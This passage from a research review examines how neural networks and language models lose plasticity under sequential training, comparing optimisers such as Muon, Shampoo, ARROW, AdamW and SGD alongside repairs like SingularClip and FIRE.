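They proved that a network can have high-rank features and learn nothing. Imagine 100 inputs, where the hidden units output zero on two and vary on the other 98. The features have an effective rank of 98. If the outgoing weights are zero and the new targets are nonzero only for those two inputs, every gradient is zero and the network never improves. A wide enough random network would very probably remove most of the loss in one step. The rank of the features is misleading here because it doesn't depend on the new targets.

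Wang and colleagues propose a measure that does, called optimisation readiness:

OR = (‖g‖² / L) · ‖g‖² / (‖g‖² + V)

Here g is the average gradient on the new task, L is the loss and V is the variance of the gradient between batches. The first factor measures the strength of the gradient and the second its reliability. With ‖g‖² = 0.5, L = 2 and V = 1.5, both factors are 0.25 and OR is about 0.06. Wang and colleagues proved that, for a smooth loss and a small enough step size, the fraction of the loss removed by one SGD step is at least a certain multiple of OR.

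They then saved networks at intervals during long training runs and tested how often each measure correctly predicted which of two saved networks was more trainable. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Measure | Slowly-Changing Regression, 1 step | Permuted digits, 1 step | Permuted digits, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation readiness | 0.987 | 0.906 | 0.899 |
| Effective rank of features | 0.698 | 0.858 | 0.873 |
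| Rank of the Hessian | 0.734 | 0.821 | 0.717 |
| Share of active units | 0.671 | 0.346 | 0.391 |

On permuted digits, networks with more active units were usually less trainable. Optimisation readiness also predicted trainability when networks trained on digits were switched to pictures of clothing, scoring 0.971. The squared gradient alone scored 0.965, so the size of the gradient accounted for most of that predictive power.

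The measure needs labelled examples of the new task, so it can't predict how well a network will learn an unseen task. Its guarantee covers a single step, and the tests used small networks, supervised tasks and at most 100 steps. Some networks that scored highly were also hard to train. The networks had been trained with Adam, but the test steps used plain SGD. The forecast may therefore be less accurate for a network that continues with Adam, which compensates for small gradients.

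### Ill-conditioned weight matrices

During training, each layer multiplies the error signal passing backwards through it by the transpose of its weight matrix. This scales the signal along each singular direction by the corresponding singular value. If two singular values are 2 and 0.02, the signal along the second direction becomes 100 times weaker relative to the first. According to *SingularClip*, this does little harm while the task stays the same, because the large singular values lie along the directions the task uses. However, a new task may depend on directions with small singular values.

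To test this, the experimenters gave each matrix of a new network a chosen number of singular values of 1 and set the rest to about 0.00001, while keeping the matrix's norm constant. Networks with fewer large values took longer to fit a set of MNIST digits. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experimenters changed the singular values directly, although values this small are extreme. Their theory, for a two-layer linear network, gives a minimum learning time that grows only logarithmically with the condition number, so raising that number from 100 to 10,000 would roughly double the minimum.

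Adam can only partly correct for small gradients. It compensates when all of a layer's gradients shrink equally. But a singular direction usually involves many weights, so rescaling each weight separately can't strengthen the weak directions without also affecting the strong ones.

*Learning Continually by Spectral Regularization* (2024) proposes keeping the largest singular value of every layer close to 1. A simple penalty of this kind is

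λ Σ (σ_max(W) − 1)²

summed over the weight matrices. The method maintained trainability across several datasets and architectures and was less sensitive to its settings than the alternatives. But a matrix with singular values of 1 and 0.001 incurs no penalty, even though its condition number is 1,000.

SingularClip limits the small values as well. At regular intervals, it decomposes each weight matrix into UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, and replaces the matrix with

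W ← U · clip(Σ, 1/c, c) · Vᵀ

With c = 2, singular values of 3, 1 and 0.1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, so the condition number falls from 30 to 4. No smaller change to the matrix would bring all its singular values into the range from 0.5 to 2.

On five sequences of image tasks, with 30 runs each, SingularClip had higher average training accuracy than Normalize-and-Project, spectral regularisation, periodic resets and three other baselines. Clipping only the large singular values helped a lot, though less than clipping both large and small ones, while clipping only the small ones helped little because the weights still grew. This suggests that weight growth and ill-conditioning each do some damage. The experimenters clipped once per task, so in these tests the method used knowledge of when the task changed. With SAC agents on simulated control tasks, SingularClip helped at high replay ratios, but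 ordinary SAC did better at one update per step.

### Muon

Clipping repairs the weights after the optimiser has distorted them. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead changes the update itself. For each weight matrix, it keeps a running sum M of past gradients, decomposes it into UΣVᵀ and discards the singular values:

W ← W − αUVᵀ

If M has singular values of 10 and 0.1, SGD with momentum moves the weights 100 times as far along one direction as along the other, while Muon moves them equally far along both. Muon's step size doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, so its effective learning rate falls as the weights grow, as Adam's does.

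An exact decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ by applying a polynomial to M several times, a method known as Newton–Schulz iteration. In its simplest form, each round changes a singular value s to

1.5s − 0.5s³

after M has been scaled so that no value exceeds 1. A value of 0.9 becomes 0.986 and then 0.9997. A value of 0.01 grows by only about half in each round and is still 0.076 after five. Muon's usual polynomial raises small values faster, but it leaves them scattered around 1. The update is therefore only approximately orthogonal, and some directions still get larger steps than others.

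*SingularClip* tests Muon on Continual ImageNet with and without its clipping method, in 10 runs each. With Muon alone, the average condition number still grew, and accuracy was lower than with clipping. The paper reports that the condition number grew less with Muon than with Adam, but its Adam measurements come from a different task, random labels on CIFAR-10. It doesn't describe tuning the step size for each optimiser and doesn't include SGD.

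They blame the remaining growth on the approximation error and argue that exactly orthogonal updates wouldn't make the weights ill-conditioned, but this isn't true in general. If we start with a 2 × 2 identity matrix and at each step subtract 0.01 times the orthogonal matrix with −1 and 1 on its diagonal, the singular values after 50 steps are 1.5 and 0.5. The condition number has risen from 1 to 3 without any approximation error. Running Muon with an exact decomposition would show how much the error contributes.

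*When Muon Meets Task Interference* (2026) describes Muon's effect on sequential learning as largely unexplored. It proves a limit on how much Muon's updates can disturb earlier tasks, but the limit concerns forgetting, not plasticity.

### Shampoo and ARROW

Shampoo, an older optimiser, also takes account of how weights act together. For a gradient matrix G, it accumulates GGᵀ in a matrix L and GᵀG in a matrix R, then takes the step

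W ← W − αL^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4)

If L and R contain only the current gradient, this is −αUVᵀ, the same as Muon's step without momentum.

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that an optimiser affects what a network learns as well as how fast. SGD and Adam treat each weight separately, so they can overshoot when several weights reduce the same error. Shampoo accounts for interactions between weights, so Pascanu and colleagues expect it to waste less of the network's capacity and disturb old knowledge less. They also expect better plasticity, because they attribute much of the loss of plasticity to ill-conditioning. They acknowledge, however, that such an optimiser can't easily revive dead units.

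They trained networks with one hidden layer on three permuted-digit tasks in a row, using SGD, AdamW and Shampoo. They tuned each optimiser separately and used the same 10 sets of initial weights for all three. After the third task, Shampoo had the best average accuracy across the three tasks. Because training on each task stopped when test error was lowest, they attribute its higher accuracy to less forgetting. Three tasks are also too few to reveal a slow loss of plasticity. Shampoo's features had the lowest effective rank. Pascanu and colleagues consider this an advantage because it leaves room for later tasks, but most plasticity research treats low rank as a warning sign.

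In another test, networks learned pairs of digits one after another. Those trained with Adam were accurate only on the last pair, and lowering the step size didn't help. Networks trained with Shampoo stayed accurate on more of the earlier pairs.

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied plasticity more directly in *Vision Transformers That Never Stop Learning*. They trained a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them through attention, on 200 five-class tasks from CIFAR-100. Its average accuracy was 59.0%, 14.9% below that of a network given new weights and a cleared optimiser for each task.

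Their optimiser, ARROW, estimates the dominant directions from the last 20 or so gradients and takes smaller steps along them:

θ ← θ − η(αI + βC)⁻¹g

Here η is the step size, I is the identity matrix and C is the average of ggᵀ over the recent gradients. With α = 0.001 and β = 0.9, ARROW multiplies the gradient by 1,000 along a direction absent from the recent gradients, but by only 11 along an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue 0.1.

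On a sequence of ten CIFAR-100 tasks, ARROW averaged 64.2% accuracy, compared with 57.2% for the unmodified transformer. TRAC, an optimiser that adjusts its step size automatically, averaged 63.6%, and Normalize-and-Project averaged 58.6%. ARROW still reached 59.9% with β = 0, which removes the correction for direction, so 2.7 points of its 7-point gain over the unmodified transformer came from something else. Sun and colleagues tuned ARROW on this sequence. They note that average accuracy may not be a fair measure of plasticity when methods differ in their basic performance, since a better optimiser can score higher even on the first task.

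Only the shortest of these comparisons both included SGD and tuned every optimiser separately.

| Comparison | SGD included? | Each optimiser tuned separately? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SingularClip*: Muon with and without clipping | no | not described | clipping improved training accuracy |
| Pascanu and colleagues: three permuted-digit tasks | yes | yes | Shampoo forgot least |
| Pascanu and colleagues: pairs of digits | no | tried lower step sizes for Adam | Shampoo forgot less than Adam |
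| Sun and colleagues: ARROW and other remedies | no | tuned ARROW; no separately tuned Adam, Muon or Shampoo | ARROW had the highest average accuracy |

These experiments therefore can't show whether Muon or Shampoo preserves plasticity better than well-tuned Adam, or whether SGD would do as well as either. A direct test would tune all four optimisers on the same long sequence of tasks and compare each network with a newly initialised one trained with the same optimiser.

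## Language models trained on one language or task after another

Most of the networks described so far are small. A large language model is a transformer that learns by predicting the next token in a text. Developers pretrain it on a huge body of general text and then fine-tune it on narrower tasks, usually with AdamW in both stages.

### AdamW's weight decay

AdamW takes an ordinary Adam step and shrinks the weights separately. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, write the update as

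θ′ = θ − αm̂ / (√v̂ + ε); then θ ← θ′ − αλθ

where λ is the strength of the decay. With α = 0.001 and the common default of λ = 0.1, every weight shrinks by 0.01% per step. A weight that gets no gradient takes about 6,900 steps to halve.

An L2 penalty works differently under Adam, because Adam also divides the penalty's gradient by √v̂. Suppose two weights are the same size, but one typically has loss gradients 100 times as large. If the penalty's gradient is small compared with both weights' loss gradients, the penalty shrinks the weight with larger gradients 100 times more slowly. A weight that no longer gets any gradient from the loss soon shrinks by almost α per step, much as with L2 Init. Results for L2 regularisation with Adam may therefore not carry over to AdamW, even at the same λ.

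### Eight languages and a Vietnamese probe

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained eight GPT-style transformers with between 5 million and 314 million weights, not counting the embedding table. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian. It then returned to new samples of English and repeated the sequence, for up to 48 cycles of 40 billion tokens each.

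After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and then discarded the copy. They chose Vietnamese because it is unrelated to the other eight languages, so the model would have to learn mostly new information. Every 95 steps they measured the loss on separate Vietnamese text, and they used the area under this curve (AUC) as their measure of plasticity. A low AUC means that the loss fell quickly. The change after cycle k is

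100 × (AUCₖ / AUC₁ − 1)

If the AUC rises from 2.70 after the first cycle to 2.73 after the twentieth, the change is +1.1%. The baseline is a model that has already trained on 40 billion tokens, so a positive result doesn't mean the model learns Vietnamese more slowly than a fresh one would.

All eight models eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The larger ones got better at it before they got worse, by 0.5% for the model with 53 million weights and by more than 1.5% for the largest. Presumably some of what they had learned from other languages helped.

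Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues added probes within cycles to find the turning points more precisely. The results depended partly on which language the model had just been trained on. For the model with 27 million weights, the AUC was 2% higher after Japanese than after English, a difference that could easily hide a small loss of plasticity. They therefore probed only after Chinese, German and Russian, which had similar effects, and averaged over three probes at a time.

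| Weights (millions) | Tasks before the decline | Training tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 30 |
| 12 | 6 | 30 |
| 27 | 16 | 80 |
| 39 | 18 | 90 |
| 53 | 54 | 270 |
| 83 | 54 | 270 |
| 106 | 62 | 310 |
| 314 | 118 | 590 |

To test whether the abrupt changes of language were responsible, they trained the three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and these models also eventually lost plasticity. The model with 27 million weights took 475 billion tokens to become worse than at its first probe, compared with 320 billion when the languages came one at a time. Abrupt changes may therefore speed up the loss, but they aren't necessary for it.

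None of the usual internal measurements explained the decline. In the model with 106 million weights, the average weight shrank between the eighth and twentieth cycles while plasticity was falling. Nearly 80% of the units in one layer of that model became dormant, as did over 95% in one layer of the model with 53 million weights. But in the model with 12 million weights, the share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle while plasticity kept falling. Some attention heads came to spread their attention almost evenly over the text, and others came to concentrate on very few tokens, but neither change consistently matched the decline.

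Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained all the models with AdamW at λ = 0.1. The learning rate was 0.003 for the smallest model and 0.001 for the largest, with values in between for the others, and it stayed constant after a short warm-up at the start of each task. They chose these rates by comparing the loss after 5 billion tokens of English, which favours fast early learning over lasting plasticity. They tried no other optimiser, so the experiment can't show whether AdamW contributed to the decline.

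### Do larger models escape?

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula to the turning points:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83

T is the number of tasks before the decline, and P is the number of weights outside the embedding table. Doubling the model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula gives 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with a billion weights, and about 9 trillion tokens for one with 7 billion.

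Some models have trained for longer than this. Llama-3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). If the formula holds, Llama-3-8B is past its turning point, but the formula gives only the start of the decline and doesn't show how serious it becomes.

The extrapolation is very uncertain, partly because the largest model tested had less than a third of a billion weights. The exponent of 0.83 has a standard error of 0.10, so the delay might well grow in proportion to model size. The estimate also depends on the choice of curve, since a logarithmic curve, which fitted somewhat less well, puts the turning point for a billion weights at only 127 tasks.

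### Longer pretraining

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that their formula agrees with the results of Springer and colleagues, who fine-tuned checkpoints from different stages of the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion weights. After fine-tuning on conversations, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the one from 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a science test. Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each checkpoint. They saw no such effect in a model with 7 billion weights, which they tested up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining.

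Much of this harm was forgetting. When random noise of a fixed size was added to the weights of small models, those with longer pretraining lost more of what they had learned. Similarly, in small models fine-tuned on mathematics and code, longer pretraining eventually increased the loss on general text but not on the new task. On two text-classification tasks, however, models with longer pretraining also learned the new task less well, even with a tuned learning rate, which is closer to loss of plasticity.

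Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue almost the opposite, that models with very long pretraining are more plastic, in that they learn new features and forget old ones more readily. They attribute this to the falling learning rate during pretraining, which lets the model settle where the loss is more sharply curved. In their experiments on four models with a billion weights each, higher learning rates during fine-tuning caused more forgetting, even between models with the same loss on the fine-tuning data.

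This need not conflict with the idea that sharpness damages plasticity, because greater curvature speeds up learning until the step size becomes too large for it. For example, with a step size of α = 0.1, one step of plain gradient descent removes 10% of the error along a direction with a curvature of 1, and 50% along one with a curvature of 5.

A falling learning rate can't explain the Vietnamese results, because the rate stayed constant after each warm-up. The two experiments probably measured different problems, so their agreement on when trouble starts in a billion-weight model only weakly supports the formula.

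### Stronger weight decay

Han, Bordt and colleagues tested whether weight decay in pretraining affects later fine-tuning. They pretrained models with 0.5 billion to 4 billion weights, using either 20 or 140 tokens per weight, and fine-tuned them on 12 tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. Of the decay strengths they tried, the table gives first the best for loss after pretraining, then the best for average performance after fine-tuning on the six reasoning tasks.

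| Model | Tokens per weight | Best λ for pretraining | Best λ for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the last row, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the loss after pretraining from 2.609 to 2.621, but the model did noticeably better after fine-tuning. A developer who picked the model with the lowest pretraining loss would have missed the one that did better after fine-tuning. Stronger decay still helped when Han, Bordt and colleagues varied the learning rates in both stages.

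They define plasticity as performance after fine-tuning, which also depends on what the model already knew. They didn't compare each model with earlier versions of itself, so we can't tell whether stronger weight decay prevented a loss of plasticity or gave the model more useful features from the start. A linear classifier could identify a text's sentiment or topic more accurately from the features of models with stronger decay, which supports the second explanation. Nobody has yet repeated the Vietnamese experiment with λ above 0.1.

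### FIRE

Another approach is to repair the weights when new data arrive. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, replace each weight matrix W with the closest matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1:

W̃ = W(WᵀW)^(−1/2)

The method sets all the singular values of the weight matrices to 1 but keeps their singular directions, as Muon does with its updates. Under some simplifying assumptions, weights close to this form provably limit the sharpness of the loss and the number of dormant units. Unlike Shrink and Perturb, the method adds no noise and doesn't require choosing how far to shrink the weights.

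To save time, FIRE approximates the result with five rounds of the simplest Newton–Schulz iteration, which leaves very small singular values well below 1. In a large matrix whose singular values are all small compared with its overall norm, five rounds mainly scale them up, by a factor of at most 7.6. FIRE may therefore work partly by reducing a few dominant directions and rescaling the matrix.

A test of FIRE used a GPT model with about 100 million weights. The model was pretrained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, then trained on a mixture of the same articles and a larger set of web pages. Separate runs of this second stage started from the checkpoint with the best validation loss and from checkpoints after 30,000 and 60,000 steps.

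The longer the first stage, the worse the unmodified model did in the second. FIRE did better than the unmodified model from all three checkpoints, and did well even after 60,000 steps. Shrink and Perturb also helped, but less than FIRE. Han, Park and colleagues had tuned Shrink and Perturb but not FIRE.

Resetting all the weights worked less well than continuing to train the pretrained model, though the gap narrowed with longer pretraining. The unmodified model had therefore lost plasticity compared with its earlier checkpoints but still learned better than a fresh network. Its earlier training on some of the same articles probably helped. The later checkpoints came after the validation loss had reached its minimum, so the model may have overfitted the Wikipedia articles. If so, its loss of plasticity would be closer to the damage from warm starting than to a gradual loss of trainability.

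### A weaker signal from the output layer

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, published in September, look for the cause in the readout. This is the final matrix w, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The error signal g is 1 minus the predicted probability for the correct token, and minus the predicted probability for every other token. It has to pass backwards through w to reach the earlier layers, where it becomes wᵀg. Ren and colleagues measure how much of it gets through:

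R = average of ‖wᵀg‖² / ‖g‖²

They fine-tuned language models on about 100 million tokens of biomedical text. R fell for mathematics, programming and general questions but not for biomedical text, and later checkpoints learned those three subjects more slowly. When they put back the original readout before training on a new task, learning partly recovered. The fall in R correlated strongly with the benefit of this repair (0.83). But the original readout may also have restored some of the model's earlier knowledge of these tasks, so part of the benefit may have come from undoing forgetting.

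In their theory, one reason for the decline is that weight decay shrinks the readout in every direction, while training rebuilds only the directions that the current data use. If a new task uses none of those directions, weight decay multiplies R for that task by (1 − αλ)² at each step. With a learning rate α of 0.001 and weight decay λ of 0.1, R would fall to 14% of its original value in 10,000 steps. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, which is more typical of fine-tuning, it would fall by only 2%. Ren and colleagues also saw R fall without weight decay and suggest that some other limit on the readout's growth may be responsible.

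This seems to conflict with the benefits of strong weight decay in pretraining. The data may explain the difference, since varied pretraining text keeps rebuilding many more directions than biomedical text does.

The theory assumes SGD, but all the experiments used AdamW. Adam should soften the effect. Suppose the signal reaching the earlier layers halves, so R falls to a quarter. SGD's steps there become half as long and each unit of movement reduces the loss by half as much, so progress in those layers falls to a quarter. Once v has adjusted, Adam's steps return to their normal length, so progress falls only to half. Ren and colleagues did not compare the two optimisers.

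### SGD in place of AdamW

Researchers have long considered SGD unsuitable for training large transformers. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that SGD works well for reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's answers. They mostly used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each question and favours those that score above their average. The data change during training because the model keeps learning from its own latest answers.

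The table gives average scores on six mathematics and science tests, with answers limited to about 3,000 or 8,000 tokens.

| Model | Answer limit | AdamW | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3,000 | 55.6 | 55.8 | 47.1 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8,000 | 69.5 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3,000 | 46.0 | 48.6 | 48.9 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8,000 | 58.2 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 59.0 |
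| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,000 | 29.2 | 29.4 | 27.4 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8,000 | 27.6 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 28.4 |

Many of these differences are too small to matter. Two of the six tests have only 30 questions each, so one more correct answer on either raises the average by almost 0.6 points. The gap was larger in programming, where SGD raised the share of problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved on the first attempt by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In a longer run of 500 steps on gradually harder tasks, SGD ended slightly behind AdamW, scoring 63.0 against 64.5 at the longest answer limit.

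SGD needed a much larger learning rate than AdamW, as expected when gradients are tiny. If √v̂ is 10⁻⁷ for some weight and the gradient is steady, SGD needs a learning rate 10 million times Adam's to take the same step.

Mukherjee and colleagues give two reasons why Adam's per-weight step sizes and momentum may matter less here. First, the standard deviation of √v̂ across weights was 22 times smaller in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, which they take to mean that the weights need similar step sizes. But if every gradient were 22 times smaller, the standard deviation would be too, and the weights would need step sizes just as different as before. Second, the cosine between m and the next gradient was −0.007 in reinforcement learning and 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning. So the old gradients predicted the new one poorly, but either noise or changing data could cause this.

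The optimisers also changed very different numbers of weights. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as changed if it had moved more than 10⁻⁵ by the end of training.

| Model and task | Changed by AdamW | Changed by SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 8.7% | 0.01% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 8.9% | 0.06% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, programming | 8.0% | 0.06% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, increasingly hard tasks | 13.3% | 0.16% |

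They suggest that Adam enlarges small updates that would otherwise disappear when the computer rounds the weights. RMSProp, which also divides by √v, changed even more weights than AdamW, while SGD with momentum changed about as few as plain SGD.

The experiments show that a large transformer can learn from changing data without Adam, at least after pretraining. But Mukherjee and colleagues did not measure plasticity, because they did not test how well the trained models could learn something new. The main runs were also short, at 270 steps. SGD may preserve plasticity by leaving most of the network almost unchanged, but testing this would require training both sets of models on the same new task with a fresh optimiser.

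### Comparing AdamW with Muon

No controlled study seems to have compared how optimisers affect plasticity in language models. The closest experiments compare AdamW with Muon on a single round of fine-tuning. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026), each GPT-2 model was pretrained and fine-tuned with the same optimiser. Models trained with Muon forgot less while learning to follow instructions than those trained with AdamW. Muon was slightly better on programming and slightly worse on mathematics. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on four datasets, with a separate learning-rate search for each optimiser. The choice of optimiser had no large effect on the judged quality of the answers, although Muon's best learning rate was about a third of AdamW's.

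Starting both optimisers from the same pretrained model can also make a comparison unfair. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, found that switching to Muon to fine-tune an Adam-pretrained model made the results worse, and more so with stronger updates. The gap shrank when they used LoRA, a method that restricts fine-tuning to small additions to the weight matrices. If Muon did badly on a new task after Adam pretraining, the switch itself could be the cause. A fair test of plasticity would pretrain a separate model with each optimiser, then probe each model repeatedly using the optimiser it was trained with.
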